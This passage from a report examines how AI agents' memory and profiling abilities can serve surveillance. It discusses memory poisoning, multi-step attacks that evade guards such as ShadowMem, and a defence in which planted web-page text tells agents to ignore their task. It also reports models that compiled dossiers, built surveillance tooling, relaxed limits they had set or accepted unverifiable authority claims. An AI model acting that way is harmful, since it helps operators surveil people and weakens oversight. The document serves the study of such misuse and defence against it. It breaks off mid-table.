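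Access rules become harder to apply when permissions change. Lin and colleagues propose a test in which an assistant holds confidential plans for a product release and a collaborator loses access to them. The next handover note should leave the plans out, but research they cite found that an agent may keep acting on a withdrawn permission. Conversely, if the collaborator regains access, the agent can remember having refused and refuse again.

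Software also checks which account is signed in, not who is using it, so a partner who knows the password passes every access check. People the user doesn't have in mind may also have legitimate access. In Microsoft 365, an assistant's memories fall under the same retention rules and investigation tools as email, so an employer can search them.

### Provenance

Provenance labels help an agent distinguish what its user said from what it read on a web page. Microsoft recommends recording the source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version for every memory entry. If a source turns out to be malicious, as in memory poisoning, investigators can use these records to find the entries that came from it.

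Source labels can lose their meaning as an agent rewrites its notes. If the agent summarises a dubious web page and later finds its own summary, the summary seems to be a second source confirming the page. Lin and colleagues describe a system that prevents this by tying an entry's authority to its original source, however often the agent has reworded the entry. The guarantee holds only if the software labels that source correctly.

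In another study from the survey, stronger penalties for untrusted sources made an agent more accurate after an attack but could also exclude true information. An alternative is to screen the notes' content. In Goel and colleagues' test, MilaMem resisted 40% of planted notes without screening and 89% with a language model checking notes as they were stored and again as they were recalled.

Microsoft also lists the logs themselves as a drawback. A complete log of what an agent learned about someone is another file on that person, which conflicts with the aim of storing as little as possible. SurrealDB, a database that offers memory for agents, partly solves this. When someone asks it to forget something, it records who made the request and when, but not the wording, because the wording would describe what the person wanted forgotten.

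### Expiry

An expiry date limits aggregation, because facts that are never in the store together are harder to combine. An agent that saves five items a day and deletes none has 5 × 365 × 3 = 5,475 items after three years. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| Rule | Items in the store | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion for three years | 5,475 | 14,985,075 |
| Deletion after 30 days | 150 | 11,175 |

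The limit divides the number of items by about 37 and the number of pairs by about 1,340. The number of pairs measures only opportunities for harm, since most pairs reveal nothing.

The lower figure also describes the store at only one moment. Each new item still shares the store with the 149 before it, so over three years about 805,000 different pairs are stored together at some point, or 5% of the total without deletion. The limit mainly prevents an agent from combining facts from different months or years, such as an old medical appointment and a recent gap in employment.

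Expiry stops working if the agent draws a conclusion before the source items expire and saves it as a new item with a new date. An agent that worked out in September which train Nora Velling takes home could keep renewing that entry long after the newsletter and the timetable had expired. Some systems instead keep whatever the agent has used often or recently. Lin and colleagues warn that such rules may preserve harmful entries and discard useful ones.

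An agent that deletes everything after 30 days also forgets things that are still true, such as a user's peanut allergy. A sensible system would set different limits for different kinds of information, and would have to sort the information correctly.

Deleting records can improve an agent's performance. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared deleting records periodically, deleting them based on their track record, and doing both. Deletion by track record improved performance most, while the combination shrank the memory most. But these were records of past tasks, and the improvement came from removing those the agent had trouble learning from. A fixed time limit would remove good records along with bad ones.

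### Correction and deletion

Users can also ask an agent to change or delete something. Goel and colleagues tested this with 100 scenarios built on an earlier benchmark, MEME. In each scenario, a user mentions a chain of related facts over several sessions, then changes one and asks the agent to forget another. They counted a request as successful only if the agent had known the fact beforehand.

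The best systems passed only 6 of 164 tests of correcting a stored fact. To pass, an agent also had to update the facts that depended on the changed one, such as the nearest station after someone moves house, without mentioning the old version. The same five systems scored between 36% and 70% on a separate test of recognising outdated information, so agents seem to notice a change much more easily than they update everything it affects.

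MilaMem carried out 47 of 100 deletion requests, and Letta carried out 19. The other three systems carried out none, partly because of how the researchers had connected them. One of them, Mem0, can delete a record by its ID, but the test didn't give the agent that function. Goel and colleagues also cite the Bemula benchmark, on which no system fully succeeded with more than 1.5% of requests. The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user had asked them to.

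Deleting information is difficult because an agent rarely keeps just one copy. A remark about a divorce might exist in the chat transcript, in a summary of the month and in an embedding that helps the software find it. A backup from last week may also contain the remark, and restoring that backup would bring it back. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI's help pages as showing that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from.

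*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) sets out a way to measure what remains. The researchers planted three invented secrets in each of 500 chat histories and compared several methods of deletion. One method scrubs the original text but leaves the embeddings and the summary alone. The most thorough scrubs every layer and computes new embeddings. The score for each method is that of its worst layer:

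residue = max(residue in layer 1, residue in layer 2, …)

Taking the maximum across layers counts a secret as surviving even if it remains only in the summary, whereas an average would make a system look good for cleaning most of its layers.

Thorough deletion can also remove a lot of useful memory. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which sources the model could see when it wrote each note. Deleting a source makes every note derived from it unreadable, even to someone who later steals the store and its current keys. Forgetting 1% of the conversation cut the agent's score on later questions from 27.8 to 13.8 when the notes summarized whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 when each note covered four turns. Keeping notes small therefore reduces how much useful memory is lost in a deletion, although the system has to maintain more notes.

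### A "Forget" function that only hid messages

Some products may not erase anything when a user asks them to forget. *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?*, a December 2026 WebWire press release about HEAMS, mentions an investigation that found one personal agent's "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. According to the release, the findings were reported in the same week as an October news story about an agent that posted a chief executive's bank balances to the company's Slack.

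The release doesn't name the agent with the "Forget" function or the investigators, and doesn't link to their report. The claim therefore rests on one sentence from organisations that are promoting a remedy. Meta's Muse also lets users tell it to forget things, but nothing in the release suggests that the investigation was about Muse.

The finding is plausible because memory systems commonly hide deleted data instead of erasing it. SurrealDB's "forget" operation expires the current value but keeps its history by default, and developers have to request a permanent purge. MilaMem hides deleted notes from search but leaves them in its raw log. The HEAMS deletion test measures what the agent stops revealing, so even the best score doesn't show that the system erased the data.

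Keeping hidden copies is useful because it lets users undo a mistake and engineers find out what went wrong after an attack. Hiding a message may be enough for someone who doesn't want a colleague to see it on the screen, but it doesn't help someone worried about a data breach or a court order. Users can't tell from the word "forget" which kind of protection they are getting.

Users can't reliably find out what an agent has stored by asking it. When Goel and colleagues had users ask what was in memory on a given topic, the five systems scored between 66% and 84% for complete and accurate answers. Mila and Mozilla have published a template, the AMS Card, on which companies can state what their system remembers, where it stores the data and what users can delete. A card would make a misleading "Forget" function easier to challenge, but because the company fills it in, someone would still need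 to inspect the storage to verify it.

### Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues turn several of these controls into a set of requirements that an auditor could check, which they call Verifiable Memory Governance. They use "principal" to mean any person or agent that can ask for information.

| Requirement | Condition | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every entry has an authenticated source, and the rules allowed that source to write it at the time | Share of planted entries that get in, at a set limit on wrongly blocked ones |
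| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace every entry through all summaries and mergers to the original events | Share of entries that the auditor can trace |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the principal asking may currently see | Rate of leaks between principals in scripted searches |
| Rollbackability | The system can restore an earlier state of memory without bringing back deleted items or withdrawn permissions | Accuracy, coverage and speed of restoration |
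| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, test questions expose the item no more often than a limit set in advance | Rate of exposure in those tests |

A system has to meet all five conditions at once. The last is a statement about probability:

Pr(q exposes X) ≤ ε, for every deleted item X

- X is an item that the system was supposed to delete.
- q is a test question, or a series of them, drawn from a range that the auditor declares beforehand. It should include indirect questions as well as direct ones.
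- ε is the highest acceptable rate of exposure, which the auditor fixes before the test.

If an auditor asks an agent 300 independent questions about a deleted item and none exposes it, the true exposure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. This result applies only to the kinds of questions and the parts of the system that the auditor tested. The auditor also has to confirm that the agent knew the item before the deletion, because an agent that never learned it would pass.

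An empty memory would satisfy most of these conditions. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the agent to reach a minimum score on tasks that need memory. This minimum must be higher than the agent's score with its memory switched off.

The framework is a proposal, and the survey doesn't report a system that has passed it. Lin and colleagues compared the published descriptions of two memory systems with the requirements. The description of Mem0 includes no procedure for authorising writes or rolling back. MemOS has provenance data, access scopes and snapshots, but testers would still have to establish that they work under attack. Lin and colleagues disclose that some of them also worked on MemOS.

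### Local and encrypted memory

The controls described so far depend on the provider to apply them. Storing memory on the user's own device removes some of that dependence, because the provider then has no copy to sell or hand over. But the most capable models run in the cloud and have to read a note to use it. Lin and colleagues describe a system called MemPrivacy, in which the device replaces sensitive phrases, such as a clinic's name, with labelled placeholders and restores the real words when the answer arrives. This works for a letter to the clinic, but presumably less well when the answer depends on the detail that the placeholder hides.

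Local storage also means that the risk comes from whoever gets hold of the device. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) reports on a forensic tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted chats with AI apps that run on the phone itself. In one experiment, the tool recovered 26 facts the user had shared, while the original session could still access only 14. The tool requires forensic access to the phone's data, so it is a greater risk when police seize a phone than when a flatmate looks through it.

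Encryption can protect memory that stays in the cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a planned encrypted version of Muse for which only the user would hold the key. If it works as described, someone who broke into Meta's systems would find nothing readable, but a user who lost the key could presumably lose everything.

The main objection is that Meta could not see misuse either. Anthropic could describe the surveillance operations in China, Iran and Mali because it could examine what the operators had asked Claude to do. It would have had much less evidence if their conversations had been encrypted in this way. The objection is weaker for encryption that covers only stored notes, since the provider's model still has to read them, but Meta's design also covers the conversations.

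How much encryption would weaken detection depends on who is misusing the agent. Security services can already avoid a provider's scrutiny by running an open-weight model. Someone who uses a consumer agent to track a former partner is less likely to do that, and encryption would hide the tracking from the only company that could notice it. No published figures compare the number of users encryption would protect with the number of people it would expose to misuse. Unlike the user, who can weigh the risk before choosing the encrypted version, the former partner has no say in the choice.

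### Whose information the controls protect

Goel and colleagues call a memory system the custodian of its user's information, which reasonably describes the memory of a personal assistant. But when an agent compiles files on other people, its user is the operator, and a memory system that is a good custodian keeps those files safe for the operator.

The operator also decides which controls exist. Rijo explains that with Anthropic's memory tool, the application controls the underlying storage. Whoever runs the application can therefore set an expiry date or leave it out. The operator of Lakana 360 in Mali chose to keep data indefinitely. An operator could just as easily set a topic filter to keep only information about religion and politics.

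A surveillance agency could meet all five requirements of Verifiable Memory Governance. It could authorise its officers to add entries, trace each entry to an intercepted call, restrict each file to the officers on the case, restore the database after an attack and verifiably erase whatever it no longer wanted. No requirement covers whether the person in the file agreed to be there or can have anything removed. Good provenance and reliable backups would make the agency better at watching people, because its files would be more accurate and harder to lose.

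## Refusals and monitoring across sessions

Limits on stored data do little against an operator who controls the storage. But if the operator uses a provider's model, the model can refuse requests for harmful profiling, or the provider can notice a pattern of such profiling in an account's requests over days or weeks and close the account.

### Refusals in the profiling study

Chen and colleagues had various models profile 30 consenting researchers and recorded how often each model declined. The refusal rate depended heavily on how they ran the model.

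| Model | No web search | Search and reasoning | Deep research mode | In IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | – |

Gemini refused all 30 cases in its deep research mode, which searches the web at length and writes a report, but it refused only one case inside IcebergExplorer. A company can evidently build a product that refuses this work, even if the same model does it elsewhere.

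Web search made profiling possible and reduced refusals to zero. The drop may be partly because a model without search lacks information about an obscure researcher. The study counts every declined answer as a refusal, so Qwen3 Coder's 97% refusal rate without search may reflect missing information as much as avoidance of harmful requests.

The researchers then tried to make the models refuse by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction sent with every request, that told them to turn down privacy-related tasks. They tested it with four models at four stages of IcebergExplorer's work, such as scoring search results and updating the file, and counted even a garbled answer as a success for the defence. The prompt blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. In the remaining one, GPT-4o refused 7% of the requests.

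Chen and colleagues think this happened because each request looked like a routine step in a procedure. A model deciding whether "lecturer" or "senior lecturer" is the newer entry has little reason to object. The researchers also tested a defence that subjects could use themselves, which was to put text on a personal web page telling an agent to ignore its task or giving it false facts. This worked in at most 0.23% of trials.

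These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

### What Claude refused and what it built

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report provides more recent evidence, from real operators. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. In the Syrian case, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, yet it helped plan the recruitment and wrote the messages. Claude at first refused the Chinese user who wanted people to "control", but gave ten names when the user asked again. In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

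Software is harder to judge than a dossier because the code for a case file looks much the same whether social workers or secret police will use it. That doesn't excuse every failure, because one of the Iranian units also had Claude work on a fake page designed to trick people into entering their national ID numbers. A phishing page like that has hardly any innocent use.

The pattern is unfortunate because a finished surveillance system can produce dossiers on thousands of people, whereas refusing to compile one dossier protects only one person. Anthropic does not mention any refusals in its account of the Malian platform.

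### Surveillance requests in system cards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, covers both single requests and longer conversations. When testers sent single harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly in 94.7% of cases when used directly and in 99.5% on Claude's consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. These figures are averages over 16 policy areas, so they don't show how well the model handles surveillance in particular.

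In the longer conversations, a simulated user gradually steers the model towards something harmful. Here Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when neither had a system prompt. Adding the website's system prompt improved all results. But operators who build their own agents normally connect to the model directly and write their own system prompts, so the weaker results are probably closer to what they would see. The tests also didn't include the monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

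Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. This could matter in surveillance, where a user may claim, truthfully or not, to be a police officer.

Anthropic reports in the system card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's ultimate goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

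The Fable 5.1 card also introduces a harder test of influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. Some scenarios involve profiling dissidents and activists. The requests often look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, classifying posts or structuring data, which is much closer to what the Iranian units asked for than an explicit request for a dossier. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure. The scores may be out of date because Anthropic has since released newer models, but the design of the test is still useful.

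### Adding up weak evidence

Even a model that judged each request perfectly could miss harm that no single request reveals. Suppose someone asks Claude to summarise a choir's newsletter on Monday, to find the last train to Larkmouth on Wednesday, and to draft a friendly message to a geology lecturer on Friday. Each request is innocent by itself, and a model that starts every session with an empty context window never receives them together.

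Refusals are forgotten in the same way. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a person who tries in ten separate sessions has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A monitor that had a record of the earlier attempts would have detected the repeated requests long before the tenth.

Such a monitor has to combine many signs that mean little individually. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how:

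odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

- "Odds before" are the odds that an account is misusing the model, before the monitor looks at its requests.
- r₁ is how many times likelier the first request is to come from a misuser than from an innocent user, r₂ is the same ratio for the second request, and so on.
- n is the number of requests.

Suppose the odds of misuse start at 1 to 100,000 and each request is 1.5 times as likely under misuse as under legitimate use. After 20 independent requests, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, to roughly 1 to 30. That is a probability of about 3%.

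| Requests | Factor | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | about 11 million | 99% |

A probability of 3% is a good reason to review an account but a poor reason to ban it. If each review takes half an hour, the provider would find one real case for every 15 or 16 hours of work. But about 30 of every 31 accounts with this score would belong to innocent people, perhaps genealogists, journalists or recruiters.

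The result also depends heavily on the ratio, which nobody knows precisely. If each request is 1.3 times as likely under misuse, 20 requests give a 0.2% probability of misuse, but if each is 1.7 times as likely, the probability is 29%. A monitor's score may therefore depend mostly on a guess about the ratio, even if it looks reliable.

The other weak point is the assumption that requests are independent. A biographer might ask 20 suspicious-looking questions for a single book. If those 20 requests contain only as much evidence as five independent ones, the probability is 0.008%, not 3%. A good monitor must also count evidence of innocence. A request that ordinary users are 1.5 times as likely to make cancels out one suspicious request, and a monitor that ignored such requests would eventually flag all of its long-standing users.

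### A guard with its own notes

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a monitor along these lines. Their system, ShadowMem, doesn't multiply odds. It has a small language model keep security notes while another agent works, and check each action against those notes before the agent carries it out:

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

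dₜ = J(aₜ, mₜ)

- mₜ is the set of notes at step t, and mₜ₋₁ is the previous version.
- sₜ₋₁ is what just happened, meaning the agent's last action, its result and any new instruction from the user.
- M is the memory manager, which rewrites the notes.
- aₜ is the action that the agent wants to take next.
- J is the judge, which approves or rejects that action.
- dₜ is the judge's decision, which comes with a written reason.

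In one test, a user asked an office agent to find a strategy document, then look up a contact, then email the document to that contact. After the first request, the guard noted that the document was confidential. After the second, it noted that the contact worked for another company, possibly a competitor. It approved both steps but blocked the email.

Keeping notes requires less reading than going back over the whole history before each action. In a task of 24 steps, a judge that rereads the history each time reads 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 steps, while the memory manager reads each step once. Notes may leave out something important, so the researchers trained the memory manager by rewarding it for correct decisions later in the task as well as for the next one.

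They tested the guard on attacks in which each action looks harmless but the sequence does damage. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the guard ran on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trained judge without notes | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Judge with notes, no training | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with notes, both trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

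The untrained guard stopped every attack because it rejected everything, which shows that a detection rate is meaningless by itself. With training, the notes halved the number of successful attacks compared with a judge that read the raw history, and far more harmless tasks went through. On average, the guard raised the alarm almost exactly at the step where the harmful action occurred. When attackers knew how the guard worked and targeted it directly, their success rate rose to at most 12.5% in the main tests.

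But the test was small. Only 18 harmless tasks were left for evaluation after training, so 94.4% means the guard wrongly stopped one of them. With so few tasks, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. If it is one in 18 and one task in 100,000 is malicious, then in a million tasks the guard would stop about nine of the ten attacks and about 56,000 harmless tasks. An office might accept that for its own agents, but a provider could hardly close accounts because of the guard's alarms.

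When the researchers stopped telling the memory manager to track the user's goals, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, while successful attacks rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%. A monitor with more information about a user's goals makes fewer false accusations, but it also has to store more about the user, which matters for privacy.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem within single tasks, not across separate sessions or accounts. The attacks involved data theft, fraud, destroying evidence and disabling security controls, so the results don't show how well the guard would recognise surveillance. The guard also protects whoever runs the agent, and someone who runs an agent to spy on people has no reason to install it. To catch such people, the provider would have to run the guard and save its notes between sessions, which would give the guard a persistent memory of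 each customer. Anthropic does monitor accounts, but its surveillance case studies include no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Investigations, bans and shared warnings

Once a monitor has flagged an account, investigators can look for others in the same operation. Shared infrastructure led Anthropic to a second group of accounts linked to the contractor who wrote briefings for Chinese officials. After a ban, Anthropic uses what it has learned about an operation's habits to recognise the same people if they come back. In the Iranian case, it also banned the organisations that the accounts belonged to.

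Bans are fairly common for some kinds of misuse. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of another Anthropic report, states that 832 accounts were banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. The September report gives no comparable figure for surveillance.

Providers also warn each other by sharing indicators, which are identifying details such as account names, web addresses and patterns of behaviour. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it. In the S2T case, Anthropic passed indicators to partners who track companies that sell surveillance, because those partners can act against parts of an operation that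 don't involve Claude.

The Kenyan case shows the value of sharing, since neither company could see what happened on the other's platform. It also shows a weakness of bans. OpenAI described the operators as repeat offenders, which implies that they had come back after earlier enforcement.

### What operators do after a ban

An operator who loses an account can open another, as the one in Bangladesh did with 29 Claude accounts. A provider may recognise the new account by its behaviour, but the operator can keep working until that happens.

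Operators can also stop using commercial services. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some have moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards and bans caused them too much trouble. An open-weight model may be good enough for much of this work, since the surveillance operations in Anthropic's report didn't use the company's strongest models. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware.

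A ban has the least effect once the software is finished, as with Lakana 360 in Mali. It may achieve much more at the pilot stage, which is when Anthropic caught the S2T account. A monitor that detects an operation in its first weeks may therefore be much more useful than one that detects it with greater certainty a year later. But there is less evidence early on, so acting then also means acting against more innocent users by mistake.

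### Monitoring is also profiling

To find people who misuse an agent over many sessions, a provider has to keep records about everyone who uses it. These records look a lot like the dossiers in the profiling studies, because they combine harmless details into a conclusion about one person, who usually can't see the file or correct it. In terms of contextual integrity, users share information with an assistant to get help, and the provider then uses it to judge whether they are dangerous. Others can also obtain the records, for example through a court order.

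Boguslaw (2026) makes a version of this objection in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, published in the left-leaning US magazine The American Prospect. Much of the article concerns corporate security. An Anthropic security manager said in a podcast that a service called Samdesk gave about an hour's warning that organisers had brought forward a protest near a visiting executive. The security team then took the executive to the hotel by another route and through a service entrance. A recent job advertisement for an intelligence specialist lists activism, alongside terrorism and crime, among the global threats to investigate.

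Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". According to the newspaper, the company was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. Tracking people over time has the same appeal here as in the calculation above, because someone's behaviour may become alarming only when a security team sees it as a series.

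The San Francisco Standard reported that Anthropic had gone to the police about a man who told Claude he had bought a semiautomatic rifle and had chief executive Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man told the newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic declined to show the police his messages, citing its policy. Boguslaw objects that the company accused a user and then withheld the evidence. But handing over the chats without a court order would have intruded more on his privacy. A company that ignored such a message would also face harsh criticism if the man turned out to be serious.

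The evidence is weaker than the headline implies. It is mainly interviews, a job advertisement and other newspapers' reporting, and none of it shows that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists or has AI agents compile files on them. The word "predictive" comes from a security manager's description of a goal. Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Still, a company that lists activism alongside terrorism gives critics a reason to ask who decides what its monitors look for, especially when some of the activists are protesting against the company.

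### Limiting what the monitor keeps

Defenders of monitoring can reply that a provider can do it without keeping a readable file on every user. It can remove names and study requests in aggregate to learn how common surveillance requests are and what they look like. These findings are enough to improve a model's training, but not to decide whether to ban a particular account.

For that purpose, the monitor could store a single number per account instead of any text. In the calculation above, that number would be the current odds, which the monitor would multiply by 1.5 after each suspicious request. A leaked list of such numbers would reveal much less than leaked notes. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the number whether an account scored 3% because of a stalker's questions or a biographer's, and a banned user would have nothing specific to contest. ShadowMem's notes are more intrusive,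 but they let a person read the reasons for the guard's decision.

Providers could also keep monitoring records for only a short time, though how well this works depends on how often the misuse occurs. If records are deleted after 30 days, a state security bureau that requests a briefing every day will still reach 20 suspicious requests within that period. Someone who checks on a former partner once a week will never have more than five on record, and with five the probability of misuse is only 0.008%. A 30-day limit would keep ordinary users' files from growing and still expose the busiest operations, but it would miss slower, more personal surveillance.

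Outside auditors could examine both kinds of error, the misuse that a monitor misses and the innocent people it flags. Anthropic already hires outside companies to look for gaps in its cyber safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests. Tests like these measure whether harmful requests get through. Anthropic also publishes how often its models wrongly refuse harmless requests, which for Fable 5.1 was 0.34% on the consumer website. Its surveillance case studies don't give a similar error rate for accounts. They describe the people it banned, but not how many others its investigators examined and cleared, or how many bans it reversed.

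An auditor with access to a random sample of flagged accounts could publish those numbers without naming anyone. The auditor would have to read some private conversations, including those of people who had done nothing wrong. Auditors would also need to see the list of what the monitor looks for, because a monitor that identifies protesters could be harmful even if its error rate is low.

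## Usage policies and law on surveillance and profiling

When a provider closes an account for surveillance, it is enforcing its usage policy, which everyone who uses its models has to accept. Each company writes its own policy and can relax it for a government customer. The law binds more people, including operators who don't use a provider, but it has wide exceptions for governments and private individuals.

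### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids tracking people without their consent, including through their "online activities, communications, or associations". The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The ban applies even if an operator only uses Claude to analyze an existing archive. Another clause bans using Claude to build or improve surveillance tools, as the Iranian units and the consultant in Mali did.

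Anthropic forbids users to compile a dossier on someone, or to unmask a pseudonymous person, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". This rule depends on the user's purpose, so a biographer may send the same requests as a stalker without breaking it. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is stricter. It forbids using agents to build profiles based on people's "protected attributes, sensitive characteristics, or personal circumstances", whatever the purpose. Read literally, that would stop the biographer from using an agent to keep notes on the subject's illness.

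OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without authorisation. This clause may not cover the invented file on Nora Velling, because her job, her choir and a railway timetable are all public. The file might still fall under a second clause, which bans classifying people by their behaviour or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes".

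| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Banned for tracking without consent; agents may not use it at all | No face databases without consent, no live identification in public |
| Scoring people | No scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No classification by social behaviour or personal traits |
| Predicting crime | No predictive policing | No prediction based solely on traits or profiling |
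| Police work | No decisions or suggestions about whom to investigate or arrest | Only with OpenAI's approval |

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also bans using personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent", but this ban adds little where the law doesn't require consent.

The general rules in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies protect activists and dissidents along with everyone else, though neither policy mentions these groups. Anthropic also forbids helping a government find content to censor.

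### What governments may do

Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges that the contract and its safeguards limit the harm well enough. OpenAI reviews national security, intelligence and police work case by case, under principles it added to its policies in October.

In these principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, including "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". A surveillance programme that a legislature has authorised with some limits would not fit that description. The ban also covers only domestic surveillance, and the principles expressly allow for intelligence operations and investigations. OpenAI also rules out using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, which is the closest either company comes to a specific rule about activists.

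Under a firmer limit, governments may not use OpenAI's models to decide automatically that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. An official has to make that judgement and be accountable for it. Reading an agent's recommendation and clicking "approve" wouldn't be enough, because the principles require the official to have the time and information to disagree.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

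Anthropic's exception for governments led to a dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following chronology, taken from the court's opinion. In January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave chief executive Dario Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

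The disagreement over surveillance was about what "lawful" use allows. Amodei argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On this view, a contract that permits every lawful use also permits mass surveillance through combining such records. The department argues that elected officials and the courts, not a supplier, should decide what the government may do.

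The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, so the Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The majority accepted that officials could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In a separate case over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The two cases concern different legal rules, so the California ruling didn't settle the D.C. Circuit case.

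Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands unless the court grants the request. The September ruling addresses when the department may exclude a supplier and doesn't decide whether the government may use AI for mass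 surveillance of Americans.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War at the end of February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which allow use for "all lawful purposes" but rule out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2 the company announced an addition that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The addition explicitly covers personal data the government buys. Chief executive Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's handling of the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

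Critics think the new wording leaves large gaps. Tech Policy Press points to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". If an agency collects a large dataset for a foreign investigation that happens to include Americans' data, the agency can say it didn't set out to watch them. EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that agencies often rely on such incidental collection to avoid stronger privacy rules. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who makes a similar point about Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even if they also pick up Americans' data.

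OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so a later change couldn't loosen the limits. But an expert Fortune interviewed found nothing in the published text to prevent the government from changing its policies. The text gives a date for the weapons directive, which ties the contract to one version, but refers only to "applicable" directives on intelligence. The full contract may be clearer.

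Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running the models in the cloud with its own safety software and on involving staff with security clearances. It may therefore notice a breach, and it can end the contract. Outsiders have much less information. The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

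### The GDPR and two kinds of file

In the European Union, the GDPR limits what anyone may do with personal data, whichever model they use. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller of a consumer assistant's memory is usually the provider, while the controller of a file on a stranger is the operator.

Suppose Nora Velling, who lives in the EU, applies for a loan, and the lender has an agent compile a file on her. The table compares that file with her own assistant's memory.

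| Rule | Her assistant's memory | The lender's file |
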